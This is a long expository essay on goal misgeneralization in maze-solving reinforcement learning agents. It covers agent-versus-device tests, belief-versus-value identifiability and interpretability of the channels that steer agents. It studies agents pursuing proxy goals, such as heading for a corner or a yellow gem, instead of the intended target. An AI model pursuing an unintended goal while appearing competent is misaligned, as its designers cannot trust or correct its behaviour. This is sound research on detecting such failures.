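Random errors from sampling actions slow a mouse down, but they rarely explain why it never arrives. If the policy gives probability 0.9 to the correct direction at every square of a corridor and 0.1 to the opposite one, the mouse covers ten squares in 12.5 steps on average. It recovers from each mistake because the policy still favours the correct direction at the next square. For the mouse never to arrive, the policy has to be wrong or undecided somewhere along the route.

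Randomness in an agent's actions can even help in an unfamiliar maze. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a game in which an agent keeps guessing what an image shows until it is right. A standard agent without memory gave the same answer every time, so it never got the right answer for an image it had misread. The paper proved that the best policy without memory for this game chooses each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct.

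Suppose a mouse reaches a fork where the cheese is on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.2, and a wrong turn brings it back to the fork. A mouse that always goes left never finds the cheese in a fifth of such mazes. One that goes left with probability 0.8 needs 2 tries on average. Under the square-root rule, the mouse chooses each side in proportion to the square root of its probability, so it goes left two times in three and needs 1.8 tries on average. A mouse that tries left first and remembers its choice needs only 1.2. Some apparently aimless movement may therefore be about the best that a memoryless agent can do when it is unsure.

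Standard training doesn't teach an agent to act randomly where that would help, though. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard agent on only 50 Maze levels, its performance on new levels fell during training until it was worse than the random policy it started from. This suggests how Agent-2875 could do worse than random. A random mover usually bumps into an object before time runs out, so to do worse, an agent has to repeat something useless, such as pushing against a wall.

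Random movement works much less well than learned exploration. Zisselman and colleagues built a system that combined ten reward-seeking networks and acted on their choice only when enough of them agreed. Otherwise, one version moved at random and another followed the exploring policy. The system solved about 62 percent of new mazes with random moves and 82 percent with learned exploration, while a single standard network solved 56 percent.

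Noise alone is the weakest of the three explanations for a mouse that never arrives, although it may fully account for the 38-step average if the random baseline used all 15 actions. A search habit fits agents that keep exploring new areas. A faint or conflicting goal seems more likely for the mouse that settled towards the bottom right.

### Agents and devices

These explanations concern what produces the movement. One can also ask whether a wandering agent's movement counts as pursuing a goal at all, and Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization includes a test for this. The test comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turns an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a calculation. We can predict some systems best from what they appear to want and others from how they respond mechanically to their surroundings. A falling stone,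 for example, is easier to predict from physics than from a desire to reach the ground. Orseau and colleagues call a system described by its goal an agent and one described by its responses a device.

The test takes a path τ, the record of where a system went, and asks how probable that path is under each kind of description. Langosco and colleagues define two mixtures:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

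p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

In the first, R is a possible goal, η_agt(R) is the weight it has before anyone sees the path, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would take that path. The second does the same for devices d, which are fixed rules for responding to what is nearby. A policy's goal has misgeneralized if its reward in the new setting is low and, on average over its paths there,

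p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Langosco and colleagues tried this in a 20 by 20 gridworld, using paths they constructed by rule rather than ones from trained networks. Each possible goal was to reach a particular accessible square, and all goals had equal weight. Each simulated agent took a best step towards its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other step otherwise, and they averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device could respond only to the kind of square directly ahead in the direction of its last move.

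The table lists the negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower score means a better fit. The last column is the probability that the system is an agent, assuming both kinds are equally likely beforehand.

| Path | Agent score | Device score | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
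| Moves at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row represents goal misgeneralization and the third a capability failure, and the test classifies both as intended. But the third result is less informative than it looks, because the device description has not found a rule behind the movement. It scores hardly better than a model that gives each of the four moves a probability of ¼, which would score 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, on 50 random steps. The test favours it only because the agent description does slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues' own random walk of 100 steps is similar. The device mixture scored 141.6 and the agent mixture 144.1, both worse than the 138.6 that guessing would score, yet the test gave "device" a probability of 0.92.

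None of the four paths is a case of partly competent wandering, so a smaller example is useful.

### Twenty steps in a maze

Suppose that at every square one of four moves leads towards a certain cell. The agent model gives that move a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. The only device moves at random, with a probability of 0.25 for each move. If k of the mouse's 20 steps are goalward, the agent model's probability divided by the device's is

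(0.7 / 0.25)^k × (0.1 / 0.25)^(20 − k) = 2.8^k × 0.4^(20 − k)

The ratio is 0.44 with 9 goalward steps and 3.1 with 10, so the test first returns "agent" at 10. A random mover would take about 5 goalward steps, so 10 is good evidence that something draws the mouse towards the cell. But if the other 10 steps all lead straight back, the mouse finishes where it began and the test still returns "agent".

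The calculation so far assumes that we knew the goal beforehand. If it could have been any of 64 equally likely cells, and we count only the one that fits best, we have to divide the ratio by 64. It is then 0.34 with 11 goalward steps and 2.4 with 12, so the verdict turns at 12. (The other cells would add something in practice, since a step towards one cell is often a step towards its neighbour.)

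If the mouse takes 14 of its 20 steps towards the cell, and there are 64 possible goals, the odds are about 117 to 1 that it is an agent. The verdict on the same path can reverse if we add a wall-follower to the devices, with the same weight as the random mover. The wall-follower makes the move that the right-hand rule prescribes with probability 0.7, and each of the others with probability 0.1. If 16 of the 20 steps follow the rule, the odds become about 1,570 to 1 in favour of "device". Even if only 13 do, one fewer than lead towards the cell, the odds still favour "device" by about 4.6 to 1, because the wall-follower is one of two devices while the cell is one of 64 goals.

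Adding to the list of goals could reverse the conclusion again. The exploring agents that Zisselman and colleagues trained had a well-defined objective, to keep seeing new positions, but it did not include reaching a particular square. If the list contains only squares, a wall-following device may well describe such an agent better than a goal does. If the list also includes "visit everything", a goal-based description could predict nearly the same steps as the right-hand rule, and the choice between them would depend largely on their prior weights.

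The original experiments by Orseau and colleagues include an example of this sensitivity. In one path, the system heads for a balloon and then turns towards another. When they assumed that an agent keeps a single goal, the device description fitted better, scoring 64.5 against 92.1 for the agent description (lower is better). When they allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description scored 30.3 and became the better fit. Langosco and colleagues did not allow such changes, so their version could classify a mouse that alternates between two goals as a device.

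### Why a threshold suits wandering badly

For a given list of goals and rules, the test shows whether the goals or the rules better predict a path. It can therefore distinguish a mouse that walks straight to the wrong square from one that moves at random. It can also identify an agent that moves inefficiently. Orseau and colleagues' system took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the test still classified it as an agent because the rules predicted its path even less well than the goals did.

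A wanderer, however, may fall near the boundary between agents and devices, where small choices about the lists and their weights determine how it is classified. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the division into agents and devices is somewhat restrictive.

Replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a probability doesn't solve this, because the probability measures confidence, not how goal-directed the movement is. If 55 percent of a mouse's steps are goalward, then with 64 possible goals and only the random device, the test favours "device" by about 3 to 1 after 20 steps, but "agent" by about 76,000 to 1 after 100 steps at the same rate. The result changes only because we have watched the mouse for longer. The break-even rate is about 47 percent, so with enough steps the test becomes nearly certain that a mouse at 50 percent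 is an agent and that a mouse at 45 percent is a device, although they move in almost the same way.

A more useful measure for wandering would be how much each description improves on random guessing per step. In the example, the best-fitting goal gives an average gain in log probability of 0.06 per step when 10 of the 20 steps are goalward, 0.45 when 14 are, and 1.03 when all 20 are, before any penalty for selecting that goal. These values don't change with path length if the proportion of goalward steps stays constant. Researchers can also report a wall-follower's gain on the same path without having to choose one description over the other.

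## Can behaviour alone tell misperception from misplaced value?

A path test can show that an agent is heading for a yellow gem, but not whether it mistook the gem for a line or saw the gem correctly and valued it. Economists and computer scientists have long studied this problem in other settings, and their results suggest that observing more of the agent's choices can separate the two explanations only with further assumptions.

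### Three agents that choose alike

Suppose an agent looks at an object, forms a belief about what it is, and values it accordingly. It stands between a gem on the left and a line on the right. If b is the probability it gives to an object's being a line, the object's expected value is

b × (value of a line) + (1 − b) × (value of a gem)

The table describes three such agents.

| Agent | Belief that the gem is a line | Belief that the line is a line | Value of a line | Value of a gem | Expected value of going left | Expected value of going right |
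|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misperceiver | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Misvaluer | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Mixed | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The misperceiver values only lines but usually mistakes this gem for a line. The misvaluer perceives both objects correctly and prefers gems. If each agent chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value, all three go left 62 percent of the time.

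Adding more objects doesn't by itself distinguish misperception from misplaced value, because an agent with perfect sight could value a green line or a red gem exactly as much as the misperceiver expects it to be worth. Changing how well the agent can see helps more. If the agent switches to the line when the experimenter sharpens the picture, misperception explains this easily, whereas a misvaluer would have to like gems less when they are in focus. The choices don't exclude this strange preference, so we exclude it by assuming that sharpness affects what an agent believes and not what it values.

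Decision theorists rely on similar assumptions. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) considers a woman whose husband may or may not recover from paralysis. Money may be worth more to her in one case than the other, so her bets on his recovery reflect both belief and value. The paper's remedy is to have her also bet on whether he took a drug or a placebo. Once his health is settled, she doesn't care which he took, so her bets on that question reveal her beliefs. Bayes' rule then gives her belief about his recovery.

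Even when such a remedy works in principle, it may need a great deal of data. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fitted simulated choices with a model of the chooser's beliefs, utilities, and sensitivity, which measures how reliably the chooser picks the option with the higher expected utility. The fit recovered sensitivity well but beliefs and utilities poorly, because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. Helzner then included gambles with stated probabilities, which make the utilities recoverable with unlimited data. For the same number of choices, this narrowed the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1 percent.

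Sensitivity is the closest thing in that model to competence, so the result resembles the situation with visual agents, where it is usually easier to tell that an agent acts competently than whether its mistake lies in belief or in value.

### What different mazes can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field and its counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) count the free parameters for a maze with 25 squares and four moves. A policy has 75, three for each square, while the discount factor, the rewards and the agent's beliefs about where each move leads have 2,576 in total. Many combinations of discount factor, rewards and beliefs must therefore produce the same policy.

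The usual solution is to assume either the beliefs or the rewards and infer the other. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and inferred what they believe about the effect of serving in each direction. Economists more often assume that beliefs are correct and infer the rewards, although they need further restrictions to do so. In the example above, we would identify the agent as the misperceiver if we assumed that it wants lines, and as the misvaluer if we assumed that it sees correctly. Both fit its choices perfectly, so we can't detect a wrong assumption from the quality of the fit.

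Experiments in several environments can remove some of this ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is slightly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it when this adds no steps. Observing the agent in a maze with different walls can show that y is rewarding. In another maze, the agent prefers y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. With a discount factor of 0.8, which Amin and Singh use in their simulations, y's reward would have to be at least about a fifth of x's (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

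Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental, because more experiments can remove it. They call another kind representational. For example, no experiment could detect doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them, because an optimal agent would behave the same way. They prove that an experimenter who can freely choose where each action leads can recover the rewards up to such changes, and that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), which Rawat and Rust cite, proves that two environments can be enough to determine the rewards up to a constant if their dynamics differ sufficiently.

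These results don't help much with misperception, because Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally. If we applied their method to the misperceiver, which mistakes the gem for a line in every maze, we would infer a reward for reaching gems. Moving the walls shows how far the agent will go to reach the gem, but not whether it mistakes the gem for a line.

One can relax the assumption of correct beliefs. In a computational example, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) recovers the same reward function from two simulated people who share a goal but disagree about how a robot can best achieve it. The result depends on a particular model of how people choose. The example also involves a different kind of error, since the two people disagree about what the robot's actions lead to, whereas the misperceiver is wrong about what is in front of it.

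*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses the more modest question of what an agent might do in a new situation under each model of the world that is compatible with its behaviour. For the gem and the line, that means looking for situations in which the misperceiver and the misvaluer would act differently, such as the one with the sharper picture.

### Errors that more mazes will not expose

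*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers what happens without the assumption of optimal behaviour. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, π, and knows that p(R) = π.

Their basic theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy π, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. A mouse that walks past cheese to the corner of a maze might value the corner and plan well. It might also value nothing and have a planner that always produces this walk, or hate the corner and have a planner that reliably gets it what it hates. The same reversal works for any planner p and reward function R that together produce π. If a planner −p treats every reward function as p would treat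 its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot dismiss the perverse explanations as needlessly complicated if complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols. The planner that ignores its reward function is also among the simplest options, because a short program can construct it from the policy. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases is probably much longer. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since any explanation can be short in a contrived one. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions, and that observation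 cannot supply these.

In their framework, misperception is part of the planner, which contains all of an agent's departures from rationality, including false beliefs. Observing the agent in more environments may not reveal these errors, although extra mazes do resolve the ambiguity that Amin and Singh study.

The argument is weaker for maze agents than for people, because researchers know what they rewarded. Training made rewarded actions more likely, so researchers can reasonably dismiss the possibility that the mouse hates what it pursues. They can also look inside the network, as Mini and colleagues did when they found channels that track the cheese's location. But researchers can't distinguish misperception from misplaced value just by knowing the reward, since an agent with either fault could have collected every reward in the yellow-line mazes.

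### 298 agents and 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young released the largest study of such choices in May 2026. Their mazes are 8 by 8 grids in which each square is a wall with probability 0.2. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.1 on each step that doesn't reach it. The goals are 12 objects, each a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which could be any of the eight red or black objects. This gave 108 agents. Another 190 agents had a distractor object in the maze for at least part of their training. For the tests, Brown and Young added a goal colour, green, and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each of the 298 agents played 100 episodes with each pair, about 8.2 million episodes in all.

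Brown and Young used the Elo system, which rates chess players from their game results, to test whether the agents chose consistently. Each object gets a score for each agent, and the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will reach one object before the other. For the scores to fit exactly, an agent that chooses a cross over a ring at odds of 2 to 1, and the ring over a diamond at 3 to 1, must choose the cross over the diamond at 6 to 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties in which the agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

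Agents that trained without a distractor had never had to choose between objects, so nothing in their training required them to choose consistently. Their consistency is good evidence that most of their choices weren't erratic, but not that they saw the objects correctly, because all three agents in the first table would also choose consistently.

Crosses had the strongest influence on the agents' choices and black had the weakest. Shape usually outweighed colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds.

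Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more but crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

### How the model assigns a value

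Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all the agents. The networks have 4.8 million weights each. The model describes an object by a list f of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. The value of the object is

v = f · S w

Here w is a list of ten latent weights, which differ between agents and change during training. The saliency matrix S is a 10 by 10 table, the same for every agent, that determines how strongly each feature draws on each latent weight. The agent's probability of going to an object is proportional to the exponential of the object's value, and reaching neither object has a value of zero.

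The model simulates training by adjusting w to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. A bonus for randomness keeps the goal's value from growing forever. In the fitted model, the value settles at 1/0.698, or about 1.43. Training changes the values of other objects too, by an amount that depends on the matrix M = SSᵀ, which combines S with its transpose. If the latent weights start at zero and training on a goal g runs to completion, another object o ends up with the value

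v(o) = 1.43 × (f_o · M f_g) / (f_g · M f_g)

The numerator measures how similar the object is to the goal, and the denominator measures how similar the goal is to itself. For an agent trained on a red cross, the relevant entries of the fitted M are as follows.

| Feature | Similarity to red | Similarity to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.414 |
| Blue | −0.477 | −0.125 |
| Cross | −0.414 | 8.882 |
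| Ring | 0.449 | −1.456 |

To compare an object with the red cross, we add the four entries for its colour and shape. The red cross gets 4.516 − 0.414 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 12.570. A blue cross gets 7.866 and a red ring gets 3.095, so their values are about 0.90 and 0.35. When the agent reaches either of these two objects, it reaches the blue cross first about 63 percent of the time.

These figures assume that the latent weights start at zero, which simplifies the calculation. In the fitted model they start at −0.372, and the same training still leads to the blue cross about 87 percent of the time. The zero-start figures are therefore not the model's actual forecast.

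The model also explains why old goals persist. Training on a new goal stops once that goal's value reaches 1.43, and it changes another object's value only to the extent that the two objects are similar. Starting from zero, training on a blue diamond raises its value to 1.43, and later training on a red cross lowers it only to 1.30. In an agent trained only on the red cross, the blue diamond's value would be −0.12. When the old and new goals share a feature, the new goal's other feature gains less value. For example, training on a red diamond already gives a red cross a value of 0.60, so later training on the cross adds less value to the cross shape.

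Across all the agents, the model predicted the preferred object in 87.7 percent of pairs that weren't near-ties. When Brown and Young counted only the episodes that ended at an object, the figure was 79.0 percent. A version that used only the last goal did worse, at 77.3 and 71.7 percent. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well as the full model, so the order added little to the predictions.

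### Can the model separate salience from value?

It is tempting to treat S as what the agents see and w as what they want. It follows from the model's equation, however, that one agent's choices cannot separate the two. The choices depend only on the product Sw. If crosses have a value of 0.9, this could come from a salience of 3 and a weight of 0.3, or a salience of 0.5 and a weight of 1.8. For any invertible S we might propose, there is a w that gives exactly the same choices. (Choices don't even fix Sw completely. Adding 1 to the value of every colour and subtracting 1 from the value of every shape leaves each object's value unchanged.)

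Agents with different training histories provide more information, since S also determines how training on one object changes the value of another. With a zero start, though, this effect depends only on M, and many versions of S give the same M. These versions differ by a rotation, which mixes the latent weights without changing any object's value. Brown and Young require S to have zeros below its diagonal, which selects one version by convention. The overall size of S is also undetermined if training runs to completion, because doubling every entry multiplies the fraction's numerator and denominator by the same amount. We can therefore learn from the histories at most how similar the features are, relative to one another.

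Even this depends on the assumption that all the agents share one S. That assumption plays the same role as a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and there is reason to doubt it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents trained identically, apart from the random seed, could come to rely on different colour channels. If two of Brown and Young's agents differed in this way, the model could only represent the difference in w, as a difference in value. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their data can't show how often this happens.

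### Does the saliency matrix measure perception?

The best evidence that the fitted M reflects perception comes from the circle and the hollow diamond, which no agent met in training. No agent was rewarded for reaching either shape, so any attraction to them presumably comes from their resemblance to something else. In M, the circle is most similar to the solid diamond, at 1.277, compared with 0.249 for the ring. The hollow diamond is most similar to the ring, at 0.729, and its similarity to the solid diamond is almost exactly zero. The networks seem to have grouped shapes more by whether they were solid or hollow than by their outline. This grouping looks perceptual, although Brown and Young don't report how uncertain these entries are.

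Black is harder to interpret. Its similarity to itself is low, at 1.585, compared with 4.516 for red and 4.838 for blue, and there are two possible explanations. The maze walls are also black, so black may be a poor cue for detecting an object. Training would also discourage an agent from valuing black, because an agent attracted to black things would keep walking into walls and losing 0.1 a step.

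Brown and Young describe the diagonal entries of M as learning rates, which fits the equations better than visibility does. A feature can be fully visible and still gain value slowly. Some entries of M are negative. The entry between cross and ring is −1.456, so training on crosses makes rings less attractive, whereas an agent that mistook rings for crosses should find them more attractive. The hollow diamond's similarity to itself is the lowest of any shape, but this is very weak evidence about how well the networks see it. If learning starts from zero, that entry has no effect on any prediction, because no agent trained with a hollow diamond in the maze.

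A direct test would compare M with the networks' activations. Brown and Young have released their code and data, so researchers could measure how similarly the early layers respond to each pair of shapes before and after training. If the solid shapes already group together before training, the similarity in M probably reflects how the networks process images. If they group together only after training and only near the output, the similarity in M would be closer to a similarity in value.

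## Does the label depend on the level at which the agent is described?

Whether a similarity between two shapes counts as perceptual can depend on which part of the network we examine. The label we give a failure may likewise depend on whether we describe the designer's task, the goal that best fits the agent's behaviour, the procedure the agent follows, or the network's computations.

### One yellow gem, four descriptions

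An agent has learned to reach a yellow line, and in a test maze it goes to a yellow gem instead of a red line.

Going to the yellow gem instead of the red line is a failure if the designer wanted lines, but not if the designer wanted yellow things. The designer's task doesn't determine whether the failure is perceptual or due to a wrong goal, because an agent meant to reach lines fails whether it missed the red line or saw it and preferred the gem.

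We can instead look for the goal that best predicts what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues proposed such a goal for each of their agents. They acknowledge that others might fit too (the CoinRun agent might be heading for a tall, left-facing wall), but for their purposes one plausible proxy is enough. Their formal definition also gives a way to compare candidates. After an observer sees a path τ, each candidate goal R has the weight

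η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

This is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take the path, multiplied by the weight R had beforehand.

Suppose the candidates are "reach yellow objects" and "reach objects that are bright in the green channel". Both predict that the agent will choose the gem over a red line, so the original test leaves their relative weights unchanged. Now suppose the agent has to choose between a green line and a yellow gem in ten mazes. An agent that pursues yellow might go to the gem 90 percent of the time, and one that pursues brightness in the green channel might do so half the time. If the agent goes to each object five times, the odds shift by a factor of about 165 towards the green channel. The new test changes the best-fitting goal but not the label, because every candidate is a goal and the method therefore cannot return "misperception".

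The procedure is the rule that turns images into moves. For some of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained, it may be roughly "go to whatever is bright in the green channel". An agent with this rule never detected the red line, so what looked like a wrong goal is a perceptual failure when the agent is described by its procedure. Reliance on one channel can also affect movement. When the agents had to choose between a red and a green line, only those that preferred the red line lost some capability. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the colours of the walls or the mouse may be responsible. If so, reliance on one channel would explain both the preference and the loss of capability.

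Some agents don't fit such a simple rule. Agent-1983 learned to reach a red line on a black background, yet it capably pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green one. Neither line appears in the red channel, the only channel that showed its training target. Until someone works out its procedure, we can't say whether it misperceives anything.

Described as a network, the agent consists only of weights and activations. Imagine a filter that adds a pixel's green value to a tenth of its red value. The yellow gem produces 280.5 and the red line 25.5, about 9 percent as much. If the next layer discards everything below 50, the line disappears, and we would probably call the failure perceptual. If only that threshold changes, to 20, both objects can attract the agent but the gem attracts it more, which looks like undervaluing the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred the colour channels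 from their agents' choices, so the real agents could be of either kind.

Some facts hold whichever description we choose. The most important is whether the line was in the agent's image. In the original mazes it was missing about half the time. In such a maze, the agent cannot have preferred the gem to the line, so its choice is not evidence about its goal. The fault lies in the code that shrinks the picture. Another such fact is whether the line is visible in each colour channel. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a grey background, every line became visible in all three channels, and the difference between the red-line and green-line results disappeared, although the agents lost much more capability. A third is whether erasing the line from the image changes the agent's action probabilities. If it doesn't, the line had no influence in that situation, whether we call it unseen or worthless.

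### The passed-over cheese and the wandering mouse

The same four descriptions apply to a mouse that passes the cheese on its way to the corner and to one that stops at neither the cheese nor the corner.

| Level | Mouse passes the cheese | Mouse stops at neither cheese nor corner |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's task | Failure | Failure |
| Goal that best fits behaviour | Several goals, of which the corner wins here | No single square fits well |
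| Procedure | Perhaps "go to the corner unless the cheese is close to the route or the corner" | Perhaps a search habit, or two attractions that cancel |
| Network's computations | The middle layers carry the cheese's position, but later layers give it too little influence | Largely unexamined |

Even at the behavioural level, "wrong goal" is too simple a description of the mouse that passes over the cheese. One commenter on the post by Mini and colleagues pointed out that the goal of reaching the top right region could not have maximised reward in training, because a mouse that got there still had to find the cheese. An exact description of what the network learned has to include several goals, each active in different situations. The commenter calls these goals "shards", after shard theory, a hypothesis about how training forms such goals. On this account, the mouse has the intended goal,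 but that goal is too weakly active in some mazes.

The network's later layers suggest something closer to an error. *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy*, the 2023 follow-up on the same network, found that when total activation in channel 121 was above 30, the cheese was almost certainly up from the mouse, but only in mazes like those in training. In other mazes, the mouse may be acting on wrong information about the cheese's direction rather than pursuing the wrong goal.

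The behavioural label for wandering depends on which goals and rules the observer lists, but here too some facts limit the choice. The agents averaged 38 steps in mazes where both objects were invisible, so an observer cannot describe them as ignoring something they saw.

### Does channel 55 hold a belief or a motive?

Readers of the 2023 post disagreed about how to interpret channel 55. Its activation follows the cheese, and editing it can redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues described the channel as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A pseudonymous reader, CatGoddess, asked in *All of CatGoddess's Comments + Replies* why it should not simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese would most obviously change that belief.

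Alex Turner and Peli Grietzer, two of the researchers behind the post, replied. Turner uses "cheese-seeking motivation" as shorthand for whatever part of the network's computation draws the mouse to a location that changes with the cheese's position. He counts channel 55 as part of that computation, so changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location also changes its motivation. He added that any motivation must eventually reduce to operations that are not motivational. On his view, someone who looks inside the network for the motivation should expect to find parts that seem only to represent where the cheese is.

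Several channels, including 42 and 88, encode the cheese's location. Grietzer thinks of each one as a perceptual gate to its own cheese-pursuing computation, because the channels seem to start computations that encourage the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

CatGoddess accepted that motivation reduces to simpler parts and that editing a belief can redirect the mouse, but doubted that such edits would give scalable control. If an agent is clever enough to make complicated plans, there may be no reliable way to get it to put red balls in a blue basket by changing its beliefs. CatGoddess would reserve the word "values" for parts that allow such control. A utility function is the classic example, though reinforcement learning agents might have nothing like one. Turner agreed that belief edits are limited, but said he was more interested in understanding the structure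 of learned motivations and how training shapes them than in scalable control.

Turner's definition counts the early filters that pick out the cheese's pixels as part of the mouse's motivation, because they also help draw the mouse to the cheese. A mouse that cannot detect cheese would therefore have a motivational fault. That may be a reasonable way to talk about a small network, but it removes the distinction between perceptual and motivational faults by definition and doesn't show that the network lacks it.

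CatGoddess's criterion is hard to apply to the mouse because the mouse only moves from place to place. It would take the same path whether it falsely believed there was cheese on a square or had a new desire to visit that square. A richer task could separate the two, such as training a mouse to seek cheese in mazes with grey floors and avoid it in mazes with brown floors. If editing a channel attracted the mouse on grey floors and repelled it on brown ones, the network would be using the same location for opposite purposes, which is much of what we mean by a belief. If the edit attracted the mouse on both, "motive" would be the better word.

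For now, the evidence on channel 55 slightly favours belief. The mouse tends to ignore an edited signal in places where it ignores real cheese, and adding the cheese vector does not make it seek cheese more often. Grietzer's description fits channel 42 better, because that channel influences the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

### A network that reuses its channels for every target

The maze network had only one kind of object to find. A 2026 study examined the internals of a network that has to find several in Heist, the Procgen game that Langosco and colleagues had adapted to make Keys and Chests. The agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and opens the matching locks on its way to a gem. The network has 5 convolutional layers instead of the usual 15, and it mastered the game.

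The agent still preferred this order when it was no longer useful. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first 93 percent of the time.

The study's author trained linear probes on each layer's activations to predict which object was the current target and which direction to move in. In the table, "conv" layers are convolutional, and the "fc" layers come after them. Guessing would score roughly 20 to 25 percent.

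| Layer | Accuracy for direction | Accuracy for target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

The author interprets this as two stages: the network first identifies its goal, then plans how to get there. The order is plausible, but the stages overlap a good deal. At conv3a, where the probe identifies the target best, accuracy for direction is already within four percentage points of its peak. The probes also fail to detect some information that is present in the network. The probe for all of conv1a did no better than guessing, although five single channels in that layer each detected blue keys with more than 90 percent accuracy.

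The probe's 99.3 percent accuracy also does not show that the network has selected a target by conv3a. In normal play, the keys that remain on the screen determine which one comes next. The probe could therefore predict the target from the remaining keys, even if the network selects it after conv3a.

Adding the same number to every activation in a layer changed which object the agent pursued, even though such a shift carries no information about any particular object or place. At conv4a, adding 4.8 made the agent collect the green key first in 94 percent of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it collect the red key first in 52 percent. Earlier in the network, at conv2a, adding only 0.3 sent it to the red key in 75 percent of trials. The most effective shift for sending the agent to the gem did so in 50 percent of trials at conv1a, compared with 12 percent at conv2a and 3 percent at conv4a. The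 agent could still find its way around, though with the largest shifts it more often collected nothing.

The proposed explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. Raising every activation may therefore put the network in a state like the one it normally reaches later in the game, when the blue key is gone. When the author separately set the activations in chosen regions to zero, the agent avoided those regions, whichever object was in them.

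If this is right, a negative activation around the blue key means both that something is there and that the agent should go there. Training did little to separate the two, because a key still in the maze was normally one the agent needed. The shift could then give the agent a false belief about how far the game has progressed, a different goal, or both. The probe results suggest a boundary between identifying a target and planning a route, but not one between perceiving an object and wanting it.

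The author warns that the shifts push the network into states it does not normally reach, so they may work through a mechanism the network doesn't use when it selects targets on its own. It is also unclear why lowering the activations leads to the red key, or how to predict which target a given shift will produce. Setting activations to zero is better evidence because zero is within their normal range. Most of the results come from one saved version of one small network, and a larger network might solve the same game differently. The author also suggests that networks with several goals may represent them differently from networks with one, so the dedicated cheese channels that Mini and colleagues found may not be typical.

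### Agents built from separate parts

Engineers can also build the boundaries into the agent. PlaNet, the planning agent that Ngo and colleagues use as an illustration, has separate learned models of the current state, the dynamics and the reward, and uses them to compare many possible sequences of actions. If such an agent went to the gem, researchers could check whether its representation of the current state distinguished the gem from a line, and then whether its reward model scored gems too highly. They might still have to interpret what they found, because the agent learned the representation itself and nobody labelled its contents.

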